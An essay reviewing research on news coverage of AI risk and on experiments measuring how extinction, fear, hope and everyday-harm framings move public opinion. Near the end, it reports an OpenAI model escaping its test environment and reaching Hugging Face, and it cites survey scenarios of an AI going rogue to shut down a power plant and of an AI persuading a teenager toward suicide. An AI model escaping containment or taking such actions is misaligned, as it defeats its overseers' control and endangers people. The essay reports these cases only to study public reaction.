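Only two of the 144 state laws of 2025 dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. That seems to give more support to the reverse charge, that present harm distracts from warnings, but it proves no more than the fall in discrimination laws did. The two laws cover the few companies whose models cause the most alarm, so a state does not need 67 of them. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, saying that it might burden companies and overlook the dangers of smaller models. He had signed several bills on deepfakes, but there is no sign that they used up time or support that the vetoed bill needed.

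In 2025 the two states that passed safety laws for the most advanced models, California and New York, were also the first to regulate companion chatbots. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the two kinds of law competed for legislators' time. But both states have large legislatures and are inclined to regulate technology, so they may have had time for both. A small state whose legislature meets for a few months every other year might have to choose between them.

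## What measured news coverage of AI risk contains

Researchers who have counted what the press prints about AI mostly report that newspapers write far more about jobs, fraud, privacy and bias than about machines taking over, and that most articles on AI mention no harm at all. People who call warnings of extinction a distraction often assume that the news is full of them. That impression is easy to get, because readers will probably remember one article about killer robots better than ten about office software.

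The counts still differ widely. A count in Britain found warnings of danger in 37 percent of headlines, while one covering 27 countries found existential risk in 7 percent of articles about AI's harms. Both can be right because the researchers counted different things.

### How researchers count frames

A content analysis starts with a sample, usually the articles in a database that contain certain words. The researchers then write a codebook, which lists the features to look for and defines each one precisely enough for two people to code an article the same way. For the rebellion frame, coders might be instructed to mark any text that presents a machine as turning on its maker. They would also need a rule for awkward cases, such as the article that praised ENIAC as "a mathematical Frankenstein".

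Two coders usually work through the same batch separately, so that the researchers can compare their answers. Suppose they read 100 articles and agree about 90 of them. That sounds excellent, but if each coder finds the frame in only 11 articles, they would agree about 80 times even if they handed out their marks at random, because both would usually say no. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

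kappa = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

With these numbers, both coders find the frame in 6 articles, and each finds it in 5 more where the other doesn't. They disagree about 10 of the 16 articles in which either of them found it. Researchers usually want a kappa of at least about 0.7 before they rely on a category.

High agreement shows that the coders apply the same rule, but the rule can still be poor. If a codebook puts layoffs and human extinction under one heading, "danger", two careful coders can agree perfectly and readers can still learn little about either from the resulting figure.

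Labeling 40,000 articles by hand is too expensive for most researchers, so recent studies use a language model to do it. The researchers label a small sample themselves and compare the model's labels with their own. Precision is the share of the cases the model flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it flags. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

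Rare frames are the hardest to count with a model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles discuss extinction. A model that correctly flags 45 of them but also flags 5 percent of the other 950 will give a count of about 93, nearly double the true number.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the best historical baseline. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

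Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the 30 years. Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, with both kinds of article becoming more common. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. Worry about jobs also rose sharply in the later years. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common.

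Optimism and fear could rise together because the same article might express enthusiasm about a technical breakthrough, which counted as optimism, and include a paragraph about losing control.

The finding about loss of control is less secure than the one about optimism. It rests on only 231 mentions in 30 years, and a paragraph counted as a mention if even one worker ticked it. Fast and Horvitz tested this threshold on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81 percent of the paragraphs ticked by at least one worker expressed that concern. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but lost 41 percent of the genuine paragraphs, and requiring three lost 82 percent. If the workers were equally accurate about loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine, or six a year. Only a few of those can date from the 1980s, so a handful more or fewer in that decade would noticeably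 change the size of the increase.

The codebook also gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as its examples of loss of control. A worker might therefore mark a paragraph about a film but skip one about a power company that can't override its own software. References to AI in fiction were also growing, so some of the increase may reflect the rebellion frame rather than the technical claim.

### The English-language press after ChatGPT

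The broadest recent count is the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which put existential risk near the bottom of its list of harms. They collected 1.2 million web addresses of English-language articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and October 2024, then kept those from national news outlets with a known political leaning. Paywalls and dead links blocked access to about three quarters of those, leaving 42,853 articles. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified reports of harm in 16,312 of these, or 38 percent.

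Of the articles about harm, 50.6 percent described societal risks, mainly political deception and economic damage such as lost jobs. Another 32.9 percent dealt with legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Effects on people's minds, such as relying too much on chatbots, appeared in 14.2 percent, and abusive or dangerous content in 8.3 percent. Existential risk, which for this team included loss of control, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental harm in 1.9 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can report several harms. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, less than 3 percent of all the AI articles the team downloaded.

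People coded the harms much more reliably than the model did. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harms with almost perfect agreement (0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa), but GPT-4o's F1 score against their answers averaged only 0.60. The team therefore kept only the six of its 12 categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the true cases. Existential risk ranked fifth of those six, and its rank among all 12 is unknown. Coding errors could easily move it up or down a place, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 7 and 51 percent.

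The share of articles mentioning existential risk differed only a little between regions. In Europe and the Middle East, it appeared in 9.0 percent of articles about harm, compared with 6.7 percent in North America. It was rarest in Africa.

The same researchers found larger national differences in coverage of other risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared six countries using the same news database and months as the first study. The two studies are therefore not independent, but the second used a different codebook, based on a list of risks compiled at MIT, and GPT-4o matched the human coders much better than in the first (an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 test passages). The table gives the percentage of each country's articles about AI harm that mentioned four kinds of risk.

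| Country | Economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |

South African outlets stand out for their coverage of economic and environmental harm, which the researchers suggest may reflect a concern for social justice. South African and Israeli outlets wrote the most about discrimination, and the researchers suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain this. They acknowledge that they lack the local expertise to confirm these explanations.

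The MIT list has no separate category for existential risk. It puts extinction and loss of control under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that also includes chatbot mistakes. That category accounted for 20.0 percent of the American articles, three times the North American figure for existential risk in the 27-country study. The same team did both studies, using the same news database and the same months, so much of the difference probably comes from how broadly the researchers defined the category.

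### Partisan differences

In both studies, the team took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of right-wing outlets' articles about harm and 6.8 percent of left-wing outlets'. In Oceania the right-wing figure reached 23.1 percent, but it comes from very few articles. Environmental harm was more common in left-wing outlets' articles about harm, at 2.4 percent compared with 0.7 percent in right-wing outlets'.

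American right-wing outlets wrote about discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 percent of their articles on harm, compared with 24.9 percent for left-wing outlets. The right-wing articles complained that Google's Gemini had shown the founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might be skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. In Entman's terms, the two sides agreed on a broad type of problem but disagreed about the victims and the culprits. The percentages don't show this disagreement, so the higher figure for right-wing outlets is not evidence that they were more worried about racial bias.

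The team's examples suggest that the two sides also meant different things by an unsafe system. Right-wing outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity, while left-wing outlets wrote about ChatGPT's weak safeguards. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few websites that published often could account for much of the pattern.

British researchers have found less of a political split over danger itself. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 headlines from the first five months of 2023 and found that papers of every leaning warned of danger and presented it in the same way. In 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen reported that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Newspapers of different leanings may therefore be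 equally alarmed about AI but focus on different dangers.

### Five British articles at close range

In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) examined how British newspapers covered existential risk from AI in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Her search returned 423 articles, but only 196 were relevant, and most of those mentioned the subject only in passing. She then chose five articles that covered the range of what she had found.

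The Daily Mail asked in a 2,040-word feature whether we are creating "a monster that will enslave rather than serve us" and concluded that development should probably stop. This is close to the full rebellion frame, including its remedy, although the writer also blamed Silicon Valley's pursuit of money. The Independent reported the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction under the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". An opinion piece in The Guardian called talk of extinction silly and made the advertising and distraction arguments. In The Times, two Oxford professors offered six ways to contain AI and argued that humans were still in control. A Scottish regional paper briefly mentioned an "existential threat" before discussing what AI might do for Scotland's life sciences industry.

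Horváthová found that none of the five spent much space on how a catastrophe would happen. They typically quoted someone influential without explaining further. Readers learned that important people were frightened, much as Norbert Wiener's readers had, but they didn't learn what the argument was.

Five articles can't show how common this is, and a close reading depends heavily on the reader. Horváthová openly opposes the focus on distant AI catastrophe and says that noticing it in the news prompted her research. Some of her judgements are debatable. For example, she treats the word "loyal" in The Independent as a sign that the press makes AI seem human, but the reporter was quoting someone else. Her numbers also give limited support to her initial impression. The 196 articles came from 33 newspapers over six months, or about one per newspaper per month.

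### Sorting words without a codebook

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a program to look for patterns in 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets by verified Twitter accounts. A codebook would have limited them to the categories its writers thought to include. The program gives each word a position in a mathematical space, with words from similar contexts close together, and then looks for clusters, which the researchers read and named.

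Many of the clusters have little to do with danger, such as those about computer chips, smart speakers, robot vacuum cleaners, surgery and the Hollywood strikes. One Twitter cluster, labelled "Existential Risk", contains "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". A similar news cluster contains both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", so newspapers apparently discussed extinction and military misuse in much the same language.

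A cluster such as "computer chips" is not yet a frame in Entman's sense, because it has a subject but no problem, culprit or remedy. Anthis and colleagues call the clusters "atomic frames" and stress that people combine them into larger ones. An investor might combine chips with industrial revolution, while a critic might combine them with environmental damage.

To see how people do this, they held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They concluded that people compete to describe AI along three lines:

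- whether developers build it by writing rules or let its abilities emerge from data and computing power;
- whether it is a tool or something more like a colleague;
- whether people should slow its development down or speed it up.

The second is the old argument over electronic brains. On the third, interviewees tended to stress the benefits or the risks, but not both. One said he would "switch off completely" at words like "catastrophic".

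One researcher coded all the interviews, so the study has no measure of agreement between coders. The interviewees averaged nine years in the field and had attended AI events on LinkedIn, and the public may reason differently. Anthis and colleagues suggest that when someone calls for strict rules because superintelligence is coming, investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming. A warning could plausibly backfire this way, but they did not test it.

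### Why the counts disagree

| Count | Texts | Category closest to loss of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times paragraphs, 1986–2016 | Loss of control | 231 mentions |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | National news outlets, 2022–2024 | Existential risk | 7.2% of articles about harm |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | American articles, 2022–2024 | Safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% of articles about harm |
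| Roe and Perkins | British headlines, January–May 2023 | Impending danger | 37% of headlines |

The British figure best supports the belief that the press is full of stories about machine apocalypse, but it counts a very broad category, which includes a headline in which Elon Musk warns of annihilation and another about robots taking people's jobs. Roe and Perkins also looked only at headlines, which editors write to attract attention. The Times ran its professors' article under a headline that described AI as "provoking panic", though the professors themselves were fairly calm.

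The period a study covers also affects its results. The number of headlines in the British sample rose fivefold between January and May 2023, as the letter asking for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google made news. Allaham and colleagues covered 34 months, so a few weeks of alarm had less influence on their average.

Each study's search terms determine which articles its percentages are based on. Horváthová searched for existential risk, so every relevant article in her collection mentions it. Anthis and colleagues included "chatbot" and "big data", which bring in a lot of routine business news. The six-country study's team took nine of its 40 search terms from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, and this may have skewed the sample towards harm that had already happened.

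Local newspapers barely appear in these counts. Fast and Horvitz used one elite newspaper. Allaham and colleagues kept only national outlets, then couldn't access many articles because of paywalls. Roe and Perkins grouped every newspaper with fewer than 20 headlines under "other".

Researchers have also neglected video and social media, where many people now get their news. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It compared 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models and health from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The overall tone was positive and grew more so. There was little discussion of risk on TikTok and Reddit, and where risks came up, they were mostly about inaccurate information. Health is a hopeful subject, so videos about AI in general may be gloomier. But the result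 gives no reason to assume that social media coverage is more alarming than newspaper coverage.

The newest texts in all these collections date from 2024. Coverage may have changed a lot since then, especially coverage of data centres, which barely appeared in the environmental figures.

### What the counts leave out about readers

Counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as one at the bottom of a business section. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI's harms, 7 of them about extinction. If each of those 7 has 100,000 readers and each of the others has 5,000, extinction accounts for 7 percent of the articles but about 60 percent of the readership. A person who says the news is full of apocalypse could therefore be accurately describing what they read.

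An article's category also doesn't show what a reader took from it. The Guardian's opinion piece and the Daily Mail's feature would both count as coverage of existential risk, though one tells readers to stop worrying. Someone who reads only the headline of either may come away with only an association between AI and the end of the world.

To compare their newspaper figures with public attitudes, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise talk of losing control of AI and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where they found a similar rise. They took this as some evidence that the newspaper reflected wider attitudes. It may, but Reddit users often discuss the news, so the posts could partly echo the articles. A newspaper may also print more about loss of control because its readers have become worried, in which case coverage and worry would rise together even if the articles changed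 nobody's mind.

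## What experiments show about the effect of frames

Most experiments on AI show that a text can shift opinion within minutes. The size of the shift depends heavily on the length of the text and the questions people answer afterwards. Many experiments compare praise of AI with a mixed list of complaints, so only some isolate the effect of a warning about extinction or loss of control.

### "Social progress" against "Pandora's box"

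Researchers at the University of Delaware ran several of the early studies, using two frames common in news about new technology. The social progress frame presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve lives. The Pandora's box frame presents it as something out of control that may end in disaster.

In March 2020, Bingaman and colleagues divided 1,936 American adults into four groups. One group read a sentence saying that AI could make life safer and better. Another read a hostile sentence that mentioned disrupted lives and the end of humanity. A third group read both sentences in random order, and the fourth read neither. Some people also saw an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, others saw two real household robots, others saw film villains, including a Terminator, and the rest saw no picture. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, paying for AI research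 with public money and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the hostile one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap of 0.18 between the hopeful and hostile sentences was statistically significant. The effect is small. If we picked one reader of each sentence at random, the reader of the hopeful one would be more supportive about 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

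The pictures made no detectable difference by themselves, but they did when combined with the texts. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the speaker and the Siri logo, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the hostile sentence with the film villains. This gap probably exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people per group, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest around 0.3 points apart.

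A picture of the Terminator therefore seems to have little effect by itself, but it may strengthen the effect of a text that already describes AI as dangerous. Bingaman and his colleagues measured support for AI, not belief in the danger, so their results don't show whether the picture makes a warning easier or harder to believe.

An earlier Delaware experiment used whole articles and found almost no framing effect. For the master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a New York Times article about emotion-recognition software into four versions, and 176 students each read one. The hopeful version said the software could help doctors and nutritionists. The hostile version said that insurers might raise the fees of customers who seemed depressed, and that employers might reprimand bored staff. A third version contained both frames, and the fourth contained neither.

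The frames affected only one of about a dozen outcomes, which included fear of AI and opinions about its safety. Students who read the version with both frames felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that readers trust an article more about AI's benefits if it also admits the dangers. That is plausible, but she ran about three dozen statistical tests, and one or two of those would come out statistically significant by chance. The study was also small, with only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect the size of the one in the national survey.

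When Obozintsev asked students what they thought of when they heard about AI, most described a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. One wrote "Robot apocalypse". Even the hostile article was about privacy, so the students evidently already associated AI with a threat to humanity.

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) recontacted participants in the national survey six months later, and 1,205 responded. When asked in the first round for the first thing AI brought to mind, 13 percent had mentioned a danger and 9 percent progress. Only 3 percent had mentioned a takeover or the end of the world.

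People who followed technology news almost every day became more supportive of AI over the six months than people who seldom did, by about 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Of 114 news stories from the period, 55 percent used the social progress frame and 33 percent used the Pandora's box frame. Brewer and his colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for the "loudness hypothesis", the idea that when frames compete, the more common one tends to shape opinion.

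Watching science fiction made no difference by itself. Among regular viewers, however, those who often talked about technology were much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 compared with 2.65). Perhaps people talk more about frightening films than reassuring ones. But this combination of viewing and talking, together with two similar combinations, explained less than one percent of the differences in support.

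The follow-up survey was not an experiment, so people who read about technology every day may have become more favourable to AI for other reasons, such as using it more.

### Longer articles

An experiment published in Science Communication in 2025 suggests that the effects in the Delaware survey were small partly because its texts were so short. In May 2024, some of the roughly 3,000 American adults in the experiment read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version described AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and schools. The other described risks in the same areas, such as pupils never learning to write properly. A comparison group read only a definition of AI. The table shows how far each article moved the average rating from the comparison group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

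| Rating | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, schools and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Belief that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

Readers of the two articles differed by 0.91 points in their support for AI, or 15 percent of the scale. In the Delaware survey, responses to the hopeful and hostile sentences differed by less than 5 percent of the scale. The risks article changed every rating more than the benefits article did. It also changed readers' opinion of AI much more than their desire for regulation, which fits Sahn and her co-authors' finding that a text can affect feelings without much increasing the demand for action.

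The comparison group is a weakness of the study. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read. The people who remained in the two article groups were probably more patient, so some of the difference between them and the comparison group may have existed before they read the articles. Comparing the two article groups is more reliable, because the same rule applied to both.

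Each article also made many claims, so it is impossible to tell which of them affected readers, or how much of the effect came from new information rather than framing. The risks article was mostly about everyday harm. Hoes and Gilardi did isolate the threat of extinction, but their headlines made people only slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Early tests of extinction warnings

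The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, tested real news items before most academics did. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning, and answered the same questions again.

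Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 percent of people moved AI up their list or added it. The average estimated chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

The surveys had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after reading about something else or just thinking for a few minutes. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear, for example when asked to list the most likely causes of human extinction right after watching a video about AI wiping out humanity. The scoring added to the problem by counting people who moved AI up the list but treating those who moved it down as unchanged. Only about 7 percent had mentioned AI in the first round, before seeing anything, so far more people could move it up than down.

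The groups were also very small. If half of a group of 50 people change their answer, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points in either direction. Even if all ten items had been equally persuasive, the highest and lowest results would typically have been about 20 points apart. They were in fact 38 points apart, so some items probably did work better than others, but groups this small can't reliably show which.

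In April 2023 Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys of 50 Americans and added a rating of concern from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN, but only 0.9 and 0.7 after two items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. The group suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. However, the stories also differed. One of the Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded that developers shut AI down. Estimates of the risk of extinction also don't fit the pattern, since they rose by about 8 points after the Fox video and only about 4 after a different article in Time. Researchers could test the effect of trust properly by showing people the same article under different newspapers' names.

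### Fear, hope and forced choices

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a danger, and a hope appeal by describing what can be done about it. A master's student at Oxford compared the two in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups read articles saying that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear version described only the risks, the hope version stressed promising ways to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as a comparison.

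The fear article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the risk extremely high, versus 2 percent of the comparison group. The article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, much as another agency approves medicines. Support was highest among people who read the hope article, but the differences between the articles could easily be chance. The experiment suggests that frightening people more adds little support for regulation, but it doesn't show that hope wins more support than fear. Readers of the hope article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and people who expect an agency to fail have little reason to want one. A pause, by contrast, appeals to people who think AI development is too dangerous to continue, and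 readers who felt hopeful were less inclined to support one.

The student wrote only one article for each appeal, so some other difference between the articles may have produced the results. The student also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes a chance finding more likely.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran a test whose results seem to contradict the success of the fear article. They worked with the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI and wanted to know what would move people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages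 about existential risk came last overall, and ranked only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24, who were more receptive to them than most.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high mark, but it only measures how messages compare. Suppose one person's urge to act after reading four messages is 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10, and another's is 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both will choose the same best and worst messages, although the first person is ready to act on any of them. Extinction may have come last because it doesn't motivate people, or because it motivates them slightly less than jobs do.

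*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey that asked American voters about several cases in which an AI company might deserve a large fine. The institute has a stake in the subject because it opposes federal limits on state AI laws. Seventy percent of voters favoured a fine if the company's AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent favoured one if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. When people could support action in both cases, loss of control drew about as much support as harm to a child. However, a power plant shutdown is far less severe than extinction, and agreeing that a company should be fined is easier than writing to a legislator.

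| What people had to answer | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the risk from AI? | Oxford experiment | The fear article raised estimates most |
| Should development pause for six months? | Oxford experiment | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | Oxford experiment | All three articles helped, with hope slightly ahead |
| Which message would most make you act? | Trippenbach and colleagues | Jobs came first, then children, with extinction last |
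| Should the company pay a large fine? | Toscano and Stone | A rogue system and a teenager's suicide scored almost the same |

These results are compatible because the studies measured different parts of the public response. Someone might think extinction is more likely after reading the fear article, want a regulator after reading the hope article, and still sign only the petition about jobs. The Oxford student compared ways of presenting one danger, while Trippenbach and his colleagues compared different dangers and did not test whether a frightening message about extinction works better than a hopeful one.

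Seismic wants protection against catastrophic risks as well as everyday harm, so it had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But the result does support its strategy of campaigning on everyday harm first. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower a whole theme's result. This happened with mental health, where a line about an AI therapist did very badly.

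Seismic did not measure whether anyone acted. People in its focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting people to agree with a message than to contact a politician.

### A book talk at Harvard

Reading a few hundred words on a screen is very different from spending an hour listening to someone argue that AI could kill everyone. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions.

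*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

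| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The change was largest among the people who knew least, though they had started with estimates similar to everyone else's. They had probably not heard some of the arguments before, so this looks more like persuasion by new information than framing. The fall among experts is based on only two people and could easily be chance. But a separate study of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also found that reading about AI safety barely changed their opinions. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

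The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Even before Soares spoke, its average estimate was 34 points higher than the 16.2 percent average AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The event raised the audience's average by about 6 points. The two groups answered slightly different questions more than two years apart, but who came to the talk probably affected the final figure much more than anything Soares said.

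Like the Existential Risk Observatory's early surveys, this one had no control group. The answers were anonymous, but people may still have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were not persuaded.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and his colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about a danger unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI.

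The first explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the message. The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk from AI, whereas it should have lowered them if this were the usual reaction to such warnings. The fear and hope articles also made people slightly more willing to look for information about AI risks and talk about them, which is the opposite of avoidance. However, these people had agreed to take a survey, and the experiment put the article in front of them. It therefore can't show how often people who dislike thinking about death would avoid the article at home by not clicking on the headline.

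Seismic's own ranking is also hard to explain by fear of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both are about mass death. Trippenbach and his colleagues connect the success of the messages about children with news reports of teenagers' suicides, which also involve death.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubled every six months, it would double ten times in five years, becoming 1,024 times greater. Most people would guess a much smaller number, so a forecast based on that growth sounds absurd to them. This bias is well established, and it could make a scenario of sudden takeover harder to believe. But none of the experiments here compared a message that explained exponential growth with one that did not, so there is no evidence that the bias accounts for the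 poor result.

The third explanation, the lack of a personal connection, fits better, since most people have a job or know a child, but the details of the Seismic test suggest it is not quite right. Messages about jobs and children did best among people over 65, many of whom must have retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Both groups apparently responded to harm they could picture happening to someone, even if it was unlikely to happen to them.

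*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and this statistically explained the difference in concern. The victims were strangers, so a story can evidently raise concern without any connection to the reader's own life.

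A real incident may make even catastrophe easier to picture. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophic risks believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Even so, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

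For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment and reached Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like speculation in the first round now seemed real. Participants also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, but in this case the comparison did not seem to make them dismiss the danger. The script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted the comparison.

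The change of script suggests that people doubted the catastrophe because they had no example of it, rather than because they couldn't bear to think about it. But Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, reported no figures for the size of the effect, and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. The focus groups justify an experiment in which half the participants read about a real incident and half read an executive's warning.

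### Duration, competing frames and repetition

The researchers who gave people a message measured its effect immediately afterward. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists, but did not check this in its own surveys. Brewer and his colleagues questioned the same people again after six months, but did not track the effect of any particular message.

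The practical importance of an effect depends greatly on how long it lasts, but a short-lived effect can still matter if the coverage continues. Suppose the 0.67-point fall in support for AI caused by the risks article in the Science Communication study halves every week. After four weeks only 0.04 points would remain, too little for most surveys to detect. But if someone reads an article with the same initial effect every week, support would be 1.0 points lower just after the second article and 1.2 points lower just after the third, and the fall would level off at about 1.3 points.

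That calculation assumes that the tenth article has as much effect as the first. The Harvard survey gives some reason to doubt this, since people who already knew a great deal about the subject moved by only 3 points, compared with 12 for those who knew a little. The more knowledgeable group may have heard the arguments so often that another hour added little. They may also have already made up their minds, or differed from the other group to begin with.

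People also hear replies to warnings. In the Delaware survey, support among those who read both the hopeful and the hostile sentence fell between the levels in the other two groups, as we would expect if the frames partly cancelled out, but the differences were too small to be sure that they did. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and still became more worried on average, although the book's author had most of the speaking time.

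Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested replies to warnings more directly in an informal survey, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (KatjaGrace, 2024). According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people took part. When they saw arguments for AI risk together with counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of existential risk than raised it. Without the counterarguments, slightly more people raised it, and the average increase was only 1.3 percent. Answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so an effect this small is hard to separate from the effect of the form's design.

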